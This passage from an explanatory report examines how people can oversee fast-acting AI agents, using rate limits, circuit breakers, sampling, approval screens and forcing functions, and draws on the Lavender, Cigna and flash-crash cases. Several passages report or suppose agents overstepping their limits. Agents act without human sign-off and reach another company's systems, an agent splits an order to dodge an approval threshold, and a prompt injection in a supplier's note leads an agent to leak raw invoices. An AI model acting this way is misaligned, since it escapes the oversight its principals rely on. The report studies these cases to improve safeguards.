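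At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the names were mistakes. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

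The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the army's rules and international law. That requirement doesn't show how carefully officers followed it while, as Abraham's sources said, their superiors kept demanding more targets. Nor can six anonymous accounts show how long officers typically spent on each target. In the Cigna case, ProPublica had an internal spreadsheet with the number of denials per doctor, and the lawsuit against the company may produce more evidence. For Lavender, the most useful evidence would be the army's records of when officers opened and approved each file.

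### Who set the pace

In the flash crash and the Hugging Face attack, machines reacted to one another. The crash is the only one of the four cases in which an impression formed partly between machines clearly influenced people's decisions. It therefore covers more of the path from agents to a human choice than the others, but people received a price rather than a recommendation with reasons. OpenAI's agents took up one another's ideas and instructions, which is the early part of that path, and then acted without waiting for a human decision. OpenAI's staff could have intervened, but a person on the loop can't do so in practice without knowing that an exchange is taking place.

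The Cigna and Lavender cases illustrate the last step, in which a person approves what a machine has selected. Neither account describes machines that influenced one another. The doctors and officers gave approvals that formally mattered, but they reportedly had too little time and information for meaningful oversight. The person who signs at this step is also likely to be blamed.

Cigna could have taken a week to decide on a blood test, because the patient had already had it. The machines' speed didn't force anyone to approve it in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna's own managers decided how many doctors to employ and what to put on their scorecards. Militaries sometimes have to act quickly, but there too, people decide to demand more targets. In the E-Mini, by contrast, no number of extra staff could have followed 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds.

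The purchasing manager could face both problems in a single order. She can't follow the agents' bargaining, so any protection there has to come from limits and records that someone set up beforehand. Her ten-minute deadline, like the pace at Cigna, may be somebody's choice.

Some of these decisions were also much easier to undo than others. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades after the market closed, and van Terheyden got his $350 after several months and two appeals. OpenAI could stop its agents but not reverse their access to another company's systems. Nobody can reverse an air strike, so wrongly approving one after 20 seconds can do far more harm than wrongly denying a Cigna claim after 1.2 seconds.

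## When should a fast exchange stop and wait for a person?

A company that can't check every message between its agents can still decide how fast they run, where they have to stop and which actions a person sees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends having a person decide at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and using monitoring, batch review or help from AI to oversee other actions.

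### Slowing the exchange, or holding its result

A rate limit caps how many actions agents may take in a given time. Suppose the packaging buyer's agent may exchange only one message a minute with each of 11 suppliers. Their 300 messages then take about 27 minutes, enough time for the manager to read about 22 words of each. Half an hour is short compared with the weeks that companies save by automating purchases. But agents can pack more into each message, and a company can get around a limit on each agent by running more agents. Reid and colleagues also list caps on the whole group, including how many sub-agents may run at once.

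With a fixed delay, agents can bargain at full speed, but the result takes effect only after a wait. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which managers on either side can still stop a deal. They also suggest a delay between an agent's decision and its action in a market, to damp feedback loops. In their example, an insurer or energy company cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it. The company then raises its price, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest provider, and the cycle starts again.

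A delay could also make this worse. If the agents choose a provider now but switch an hour later, they may all arrive after the price has gone up, so they would need to check the price again before switching. A delay also protects a company only if a person or an automatic check uses the time.

Batching means collecting offers or requests over a period and dealing with them together. Agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market favoured the first proposal to arrive, but not the first business in a list. An agent that waited until a closing time and then read all the proposals as one list would probably favour early proposals less, but this needs testing. Batches also help human reviewers see patterns, such as one supplier winning nine orders in a row. But they make it easy to sign off on everything at once, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with 50 claims at a time.

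### Budgets and thresholds

A budget stops an agent once it has spent a certain amount, taken a certain number of steps or run for a certain time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two trials in which an Anthropic model ran an office vending machine. At Anthropic's office, it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. At the Wall Street Journal, a later version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A limit on total losses would have caught both the cube sales and the PlayStation giveaway. A rule that sent every item worth over $100 to a person would have caught the PlayStation but missed the cubes, because each sale lost only a little.

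But a budget can run out halfway through a task. If the purchasing agent has ordered the boxes but not the lorry, stopping may be worse than carrying on. The company therefore needs to choose safe stopping points, or reserve enough of the budget to finish or cancel what the agent has started.

With a threshold, the agent asks for approval only when an action could do enough harm or would be hard to undo. A rough calculation helps decide where to set it:

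value of a check = chance of a serious mistake × loss it would cause × chance that the reviewer catches it

The order for 40,000 boxes at 20 cents each is worth $8,000. If there is a 1% chance of wasting the whole amount, and the manager catches half of such mistakes, her check is worth $40. Ten minutes of her time at $60 an hour costs $10, so she should check unless the wait costs more than $30. If she caught only 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers who approved commands for a coding agent, the check would be worth about $11, barely more than the cost of her time. If the company could cancel a bad order for $200, a check that caught half of mistakes would be worth only $1.

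This calculation uses averages, so it suits losses a company can absorb. It is a poor guide to an action that could bankrupt the company or injure someone, especially since nobody knows the real chance of a mistake that has never happened.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways for a request to reach a person. The system's designers can require review of particular actions, an agent can ask when it is uncertain, or an orchestrator can ask when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. The designers' rules are the most dependable because they don't rely on an agent to recognise that something is wrong. But fixed rules only cover what the designers thought of. An agent that may spend up to $5,000 without approval could avoid review by splitting the packaging order in two, and a supplier's agent that knew the limit could quote $4,990. Limits on total spending with each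 supplier would make this harder.

The agent also has to check the limit at the right time. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the figure to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that takes several days, so it commits the company to more than $10,000. The agent could have prevented this by asking for confirmation just before making the deal.

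The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible if an agent's record covers the same kind of action. For example, a thousand good orders for boxes are weak evidence that an agent should sign a five-year lease.

### Fifteen seconds for programs, five minutes for people

A circuit breaker halts an automated process when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. The best-tested ones are in stock markets. According to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), US exchanges filed a plan in April 2011 to replace the single-stock trading pauses introduced after the flash crash with a system called limit up-limit down. The SEC (2019) later made the trial system permanent.

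The system gives each share a band of permitted prices. The SEC describes the centre of the band as the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. In the version regulators first approved, the band extended 5% either way for shares in the main indices and 10% for most others, and was twice as wide around the opening and close, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

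Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $20 and can trade only between $19 and $21. If the cheapest offer to sell falls to $19, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if, before the countdown ends, buyers take all the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, according to the LULD Plan, the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

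Fifteen seconds is too short for most people to find out why a price is falling, but it gives programs plenty of time to correct a stray order or send new ones. People only need to get involved if that doesn't work. A purchasing platform could copy this by holding a strange bid for a few seconds while the agents confirm it, and alerting a manager only if they can't.

The band can miss a slow fall because it moves with the price. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute is never much more than 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 26% in half an hour without triggering a pause. The rule for the whole market instead measures the fall from the previous day's close. As MarketBeat (2020) explains, a 7% fall halts all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Agents similarly need both a rate limit to catch sudden bursts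 of activity and a budget to catch slow losses like those on the metal cubes.

### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020). The S&P 500 still ended the first two of those days down 7.6% and 9.5%. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) suggested that the halts may have slowed the fall, and reported critics' fear that nervous investors would rush to sell before a halt.

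The prospect of a trading halt can push prices toward the threshold that triggers it, which is known as the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which this happens even though investors behave rationally. According to MIT Sloan, investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they are less willing to hold shares when it starts. The price has to drop to attract buyers who will accept that risk, which brings the halt closer and makes the remaining investors more eager to sell. The model predicts that trading and price swings will increase sharply near the threshold, and Chen and colleagues report market data that support this prediction.

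Evidence from the four American halts is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the 7% threshold, but also that it was hard to know what would have happened without the threshold. The comparison includes only days when the market fell the full 7%, and leaves out days when the fall slowed and reversed at 6%. Some acceleration might therefore appear even if the threshold had no effect.

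*Circuit breakers and market quality* examined detailed trade and quote records around the same four halts and found that traders tended to hold back just beforehand, the opposite of a magnet effect. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew immediately after reopening, but purchases of the hardest-hit shares also increased. It concluded that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market. All of this evidence comes from four halts in one month that shared one underlying cause.

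Market-wide circuit breakers worked less well in China, where the exchanges introduced one in early January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Individual investors dominate that market, which may be one reason for the difference.

The magnet effect matters for AI agents because a program can track its distance from a known threshold more closely than a person can. If a purchasing platform always paused after 500 offers, suppliers' agents might rush to close deals around the 480th. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger from participants. However, honest participants then can't plan for the pause. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that halting trade when prices become too volatile, instead of when they reach a fixed level, would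 weaken the effect.

A stock market can reopen after a pause without anyone's approval. The research therefore shows how a pause affects trading, but not whether a person given 15 minutes to review an agent's decision will use the time well.

### Checking 299 actions out of thousands

Actions that don't trigger a stop still need some checking, and a company can do this by reviewing a random sample. The chance of finding at least one error depends on three numbers:

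chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − *e* × *d*)ⁿ

Here *e* is the share of actions with an error, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches when she sees them, and *n* is the number of actions she checks. If 1% of actions contain an error and she catches every error she sees, she needs to check 299 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If she catches only 13.6%, she needs to check about 2,200.

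The number hardly depends on the total number of actions, provided the total is much larger than 299. The 50 agents in the earlier example took 1,000 actions an hour, and checking every action took 50 people. Over an eight-hour day, 299 actions are less than 4% of the total. Checking them at three minutes each takes about 15 hours, or a day's work for two people. At the lower detection rate, the company would need 14 people.

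A clean sample can mislead if the company assumes that its reviewers catch everything. If reviewers who catch every error find none in 299 actions, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, the true rate could be about 7%. The company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors. That rate may be much higher than 13.6%, because the work doesn't have to wait for the sample, so reviewers can take their time.

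The sample also has to be random. If the reviewer checks 299 consecutive actions from Monday morning, she will miss a fault that appears only when a certain supplier logs in on Thursdays.

Sampling suits frequent actions that a company can undo. Suppose the agents make 80 errors in a day's 8,000 actions. A reviewer who catches every error in the sample would find about three, and the other 77 would already have taken effect. But many of the errors may have the same cause, such as a misread freight charge. Once the reviewer finds one of these, the company can search its records for others with that cause and reverse them.

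Sampling doesn't work for rare, irreversible actions. If one of the day's 8,000 actions would wipe out the company's customer records, a sample of 299 would have less than a 4% chance of including it, and even then the reviewer would see it too late. A company with ten such actions a year has too few to sample, but it can have someone check all ten before they happen. It can accept a low error rate on routine orders after a few hundred clean checks, but it would need about 3,000 clean checks to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, even if its reviewers made no mistakes.

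### Who can call a halt

Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations on a platform with common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet.

An organisation that runs all the agents can impose any of these controls itself, but it is difficult to make sure that a stop reaches every agent. Sub-agents may keep working unnoticed if someone shuts down only their orchestrator. Reid and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pass the shutdown on and that every agent expire after a set time. They also warn that a company may wrongly believe it runs all the agents. For example, a system for dealing with human suppliers will include another company's agent as soon as one supplier starts using one.

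On a shared platform, a company can stop its own agents but not anyone else's. The operator can hold every transaction or pause the market if the platform's terms allow it. It can also see patterns that no member sees alone, such as thousands of agents switching supplier at once. Reid and colleagues suggest a graduated response that begins with rate limits and ends with a pause for everyone. An operator that earns a fee on every deal may be reluctant to set a low threshold for intervening, so it would help if members agreed on the threshold in advance.

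*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter arrangement for large future markets of agents. These markets would be separated from the internet and the real financial system, and people would verify payments, code and messages before these can affect anything outside. Agents could then bargain at full speed, since a mistake could do little harm until it left the market. But people would have to check everything that left, which for a platform like Keelvar would mean every purchase, though probably not every message that led to it.

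No one can stop every agent on the open internet. A faulty tool in a public directory might reach agents on dozens of platforms, and Reid and colleagues write that no single operator could halt the spread. Operators have no forum for planning a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if a halt cost other people money. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats the power to stop an agent as a legal question in its own right, rather than as one of a human overseer's many duties. Coordination is imperfect even among the US stock exchanges, which share a rule for market-wide halts but reopened at noticeably different times in March 2020.

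A company whose agents work on the open internet can still limit what they spend, restrict which strangers they deal with and decide when they withdraw. It can pull its agents out of an exchange that has gone wrong, but the other parties may continue without them.

### The buyer who waits alone

The manager who takes an hour to check her packaging order may find that a rival has bought the boxes. Suppose two companies want the same 40,000 boxes at 20 cents, and whoever misses out pays 22 cents elsewhere, or $800 more. If both buyers answer at the same speed, each has an even chance of getting the cheaper boxes. Checking takes an hour and avoids mistakes that would cost $300 on average. The manager's average cost, compared with getting the cheaper boxes and making no mistakes, is then:

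| | Rival checks first | Rival accepts at once |
|---|---|---|
| She checks first | $400 | $800 |
| She accepts at once | $300 | $700 |

Accepting at once saves her $100 whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. So both skip the check and face an average cost of $700, instead of the $400 they would face if both checked. Neither company can fix this by training its manager better or telling her to be more careful.

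A platform could fix it by requiring every offer to stay open for an hour, treating all acceptances within that hour as simultaneous, and choosing between them by price or by lot. Neither buyer would then gain anything by skipping the check, and both would face the $400 cost. The hour alone would not be enough, because the buyers would still race if the first acceptance won.

Suppliers would pay for part of this, because their costs might rise during the hour, and they would probably quote slightly higher prices to cover that risk. On Keelvar's platform, the extra hour would lengthen the median agent-run purchase from about two hours to about three. Buyers and suppliers who dislike the wait might move to a platform without one, which would start the same race between platforms.

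A clearance period is an alternative for offers that can't wait. The manager's agent accepts at once, and she has an hour to cancel. But if cancelling is free, buyers' agents could reserve boxes from every supplier and release most of them at the last minute. A small cancellation fee would discourage this and still cost the manager much less than a bad contract.

The rush to accept also depends on how much a check is worth. In this example, answering first improves her position by $400, so if a check saved more than that on average, she should wait even if her rival doesn't. Companies can therefore review their riskiest deals even if their rivals don't. They need common rules mainly for the many middling deals, where a check is worth having but not worth losing the offer for.

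### When waiting does the harm

Pausing can be the wrong response when harm is already under way. If an attacker is copying a company's files at two in the morning, a defensive agent that waits for approval may not get it until all the files have been copied. Some companies already let agents act in urgent situations. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to working hardware.

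A company can respond to this objection by approving emergency actions in advance, so that people still decide what authority an agent has, and do so when they have time to think. They decide what the agent may do, for how long and on what scale, and choose actions they can undo. For example, they might allow it to disconnect up to 20 computers for 30 minutes and wake the engineer on duty, but not to delete anything.

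Advance approval has its own risks. A disconnected computer is easy to reconnect, but if it runs hospital equipment, the harm done in those 30 minutes may be irreversible. An attacker might also trick the agent into disconnecting healthy machines, which is why the limit of 20 matters. The company should leave critical machines off the list or arrange a backup for them, and practise reconnecting the others so that staff know how to do it.

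The company also has to decide what happens if the engineer doesn't answer. For the packaging order, the offer can lapse, because the manager can buy boxes elsewhere. If a disconnected computer is still trying to send out customer records after 30 minutes, reconnecting it automatically could cause more harm than leaving it disconnected until someone wakes up.

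## What should the reviewer see and do before deciding?

A pause gives the purchasing manager time to think, but she can spend all of it reading the agents' account and end up agreeing with it. To judge independently, she needs information from sources other than that account, and she should preferably form her own view before reading it.

### Errors that people missed in full logs

A company could show the reviewer everything the agents did. The Microsoft Research project *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It displays its plan, every action, regular summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to run three errands at once and could step in at any point.

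One of the nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong. So did five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

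Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and at least one was also wrong. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant believed the log, and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people whether finished answers were correct. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short paragraph that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent that invites bids, compares them and negotiates also appears to follow a reasonable process, even if it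 has misread a freight charge.

### A better interface and more misplaced confidence

For the last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The log then listed the agent's assumptions, such as the breed of dog it had chosen when the user named none. Every item linked to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the plain log and four with the new interface, and half the answers they judged were wrong.

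| | Plain log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per judgment | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the plain log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole difference comes from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the plain log. With the new interface, people found errors about 40 seconds sooner, but they were also surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

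The interface showed a green tick for every requirement the agent's own log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Unlike them, the purchasing manager can't redo the negotiation to check the result.

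### Approving the consequence instead of the step

A reviewer with an accurate log must still connect its entries. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

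To expose such cases, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. A short statement above the buttons gives the combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind this statement and decides for herself whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

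Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six safe and six unsafe, on one of four screens. That made 960 decisions:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
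| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts by consequence cut unsafe approvals further, from 39 to 29 out of 120, but after statistical adjustment the true effect could be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer to four more. Users of the ledger approved 37 fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the short description, but only seven fewer safe ones, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

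Because of the extra care, a reviewer working at these speeds would get through about 108 requests an hour on the ledger, compared with about 220 as short prompts. Volunteers also rated the ledger as much more demanding (43 on a standard workload scale, against 27 for the short prompts). A company that adopts such a screen would have to send each reviewer fewer requests.

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on links across several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues think one statement may be too compressed for a chain that runs through several files. A packaging recommendation that three agents have worked on could easily involve such a chain.

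Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment. If the ledger's rates held when one request in 100 was unsafe, then out of 1,000 requests, reviewers would correctly refuse about eight and mistakenly refuse about 140. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who almost never see a violation may stop looking for one.

### When the agents write the summary

When an agent condenses 300 messages into a page, its summary can repeat a change of wording that it should reveal. Suppose the manager asked for boxes "by Friday", and one agent changed this to "before Friday" during the exchange. One supplier offers Thursday delivery at 20 cents a box, and another offers Friday morning delivery at 19 cents. The summarising agent lists "arrives before Friday" as a requirement and marks that the first supplier meets it and the second doesn't. Both marks are correct for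 the requirement as written, but the manager pays $400 more for 40,000 boxes.

A summarising agent also reads the other agents' rationales, which accounted for most of the influence in the Taiwanese recall experiment. If the rationales persuade it that speed matters most, it may leave out the slower offers. A second agent checking the summary would need to compare it with the offers and the manager's own words, because the rationales may have the same slant as the summary.

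Hossain and colleagues avoid part of this problem. Separate software records the agent's commands and their effects, ignores the agent's description of them, and works out the consequence without using a language model. A record like this should have shown two items in the pizza basket. It is much better suited to tracing where a file came from than to detecting that a paragraph overstates the importance of speed.

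The record can also miss things. In a test without human reviewers, the software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as unknown. With a complete record, it caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when the researchers withheld part of the record. If the software missed a violation, the manager would see a reassuring screen. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues call the summary "a new point of trust" and want to test deliberately wrong summaries next.

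### Sources, rejected offers and dissent

Provenance is a record of which source or agent each claim came from. On the manager's page, "delivers on Thursday" could link to the supplier's signed offer, the company's own delivery records, or only another agent's guess. She should trust these very differently, but without the links she couldn't tell them apart.

Hossain and colleagues' software also tracks what went into each file. When an agent writes something new, the software applies this rule:

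sources of the new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

The new file's list of sources includes every source of everything the agent used to write it. If one agent read a supplier's sales brochure, the final recommendation still lists the brochure as a source, even if no sentence repeats it. This would have been useful in the recall experiment, where the comments changed verdicts but agents rarely restated a claim from them. With these links removed, the software caught 48 of 80 violations, down from 69.

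But if every agent reads all 11 suppliers' messages, every sentence on the page carries 11 marks and the manager learns nothing from them. It would be more useful to mark only the sources that deserve suspicion, such as marketing text, and to link ordinary claims to their evidence.

The link should lead to the exact line. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Linking to the sentence about freight, rather than to the whole 40-page contract, makes checking easier than doing the task alone.

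Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies also wanted to see paths the agent hadn't taken and information it had looked for but not found. One said of the agent's own citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". For the packaging order, this means showing the reviewer some rejected offers. If the agent picks which ones to show, it may pick weak offers that make its choice look good, even without intent to mislead. A fixed rule is safer, such as always showing the cheapest rejected offer and the one with the earliest delivery.

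The page should also show any disagreement among the reviewing agents, using verdicts they recorded before seeing one another's. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenter made people much less likely to follow the majority, but a three-to-two split didn't make people's answers more accurate. "One agent disagrees" is therefore less useful than "one agent disagrees because the penalty for late delivery is capped at $200", because the manager can look up the cap. Showing rejected offers also seems sensible, but none of these experiments measured whether it improves decisions.

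### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think as they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time.

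In one design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds to see it. In the third, they saw it only if they asked. The comparison groups got the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people in the comparison groups chose its ingredient 64% of the time, and people using a design that forced them to think did so 48% of the time. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing design, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. So even with forced thinking, many people did worse on these questions than they would have without the advice.

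Over all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% against 56%). People did better with them when the AI was wrong, so they must have made slightly worse use of the AI when it was right. They also rated the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how long decisions took, though one design included the 30-second wait. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

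The benefits seemed to go mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people improved from 2% to 11% on the whole task, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. At finding the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

### Later tests with experts and plans

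Professionals have also tried deciding before seeing the AI's assessment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, and others saw it only after recording their own.

Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and found it less useful. They took no longer overall. But they rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's assessment, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first can therefore leave people anchored on their own answer instead of the AI's. This is a disadvantage when the AI is more accurate, as it was here, although even those who saw its assessment from the start gained only slightly in accuracy.

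*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Forcing seems to help in some tasks but not others, and nobody has yet worked out which.

The content of a forced question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

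The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, though, so a company that let its reviewers choose would probably have ended up with the less effective question. Participants judged the AI's work and gave feedback on it but didn't do the writing tasks themselves, and a bad writing plan does less harm than a bad contract. Still, writing plans are more like agents' handoffs than pictures of meals are, and adding the question "What does this recommendation assume?" to a page takes little effort.

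### Friction, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose combining such friction with changes in how companies organise reviewers' work. They ran no experiments, and some of their proposals have much more evidence behind them than others.

Friction has the best evidence. Buçinca and colleagues tested having people decide first, wait, or ask for the advice, and Ghosh and colleagues tested a question much like the ones Mitchell and colleagues suggest for high-stakes moments. But results vary by task, and all these sessions were short. People who face the same question every day for a year may answer it as automatically as they click "approve".

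Planted errors have proved useful for measuring reviewers' attention, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes reviewers better.

Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues support it partly with a 1996 paper, which predates language models, on how dividing tasks between people and machines affects monitoring. Moving people to new tasks to prevent boredom could also mean losing what they know about the old ones, because a newcomer wouldn't know which supplier delivered late last winter. Having the same buyer alternate between AI-assisted and unaided orders would avoid this.

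Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill that checking requires. This benefit is plausible but untested for overseers of agents, and the practice takes a lot of time. A buyer who did two orders a week by hand, at two hours each, would spend a tenth of a 40-hour week on it. A quicker version would hide the agents' recommendation on a random tenth of orders until she had chosen from the original offers. The company would also learn how often she agrees with the agents when she can't see their answer.

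Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who gains from the approval, and to stop rewarding volume. These measures need less proof than the other proposals, because a buyer whose bonus depends on closing orders has a reason to accept a doubtful one, however good her review screen is.

They also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped checking, such as review times that fall while approvals stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people who know they are being timed can defeat the measure by leaving the page open. They propose two new signs: reviewers stop asking for information when the stakes rise, and agents' writing becomes easier to skim as reviewers tire.

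### The packaging page, redesigned

The manager's original page had one supplier, the agents' reasons and a ten-minute deadline. A better version would have two screens.

The first shows her instruction exactly as she wrote it and lists all 11 offers in random order, with each offer's delivery date, late penalty and price including freight. Ordinary software fills in the table from forms the suppliers complete, so no agent decides what to leave out. She also recognizes the name of the supplier that let her down last winter. She marks the offer she prefers and briefly notes why.

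The second screen puts the agents' recommendation next to her choice:

| Part of the screen | What it might show |
|---|---|
| The exact commitment | 40,000 boxes at 20 cents, $8,000 in total, $200 to cancel |
| Her choice | 19 cents a box, delivery on Friday morning |
| Her words and the rule the agents applied | "By Friday" and "before Friday" |
| Rejected offers, picked by a fixed rule | The cheapest, and the one with the earliest delivery |
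| Verdicts recorded separately | Two agents in favour, one against because of the penalty clause |
| Information not found | No delivery record for the recommended supplier |

Each figure links to the line in the offer that it came from. Before the reviewer decides, the screen prompts her to identify what the recommendation assumes. Here the assumption is in the third row and is worth $400. She can choose her own offer with one click, just as she can accept the agents' offer, so disagreeing takes no extra work.

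If the text on the second screen is 200 words long, she can read it in under a minute, and the whole review might take five minutes. A review of that length is worth doing for an $8,000 order but not for a box of pens. A search with 300 suppliers would need a filter before the first screen, and she should be able to see and change the filter's rules.

The company should compare the new page with the old one before relying on it. It could plant faulty recommendations in both and count how many the buyers catch and how many good recommendations they turn down. Radiologists who decided first stuck to their own view even when the AI was right, and buyers might do the same.

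Neither screen can show an offer that the agents never asked for. The page therefore needs a third button, next to "accept" and "refuse", that lets her send the agents back to the suppliers with her question and ask for more time.

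## What do laws require of the person in the loop?

European law doesn't require the manufacturer to give its purchasing manager a better page. Most duties in the EU's AI Act, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act doesn't treat buying boxes as a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or because its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice.

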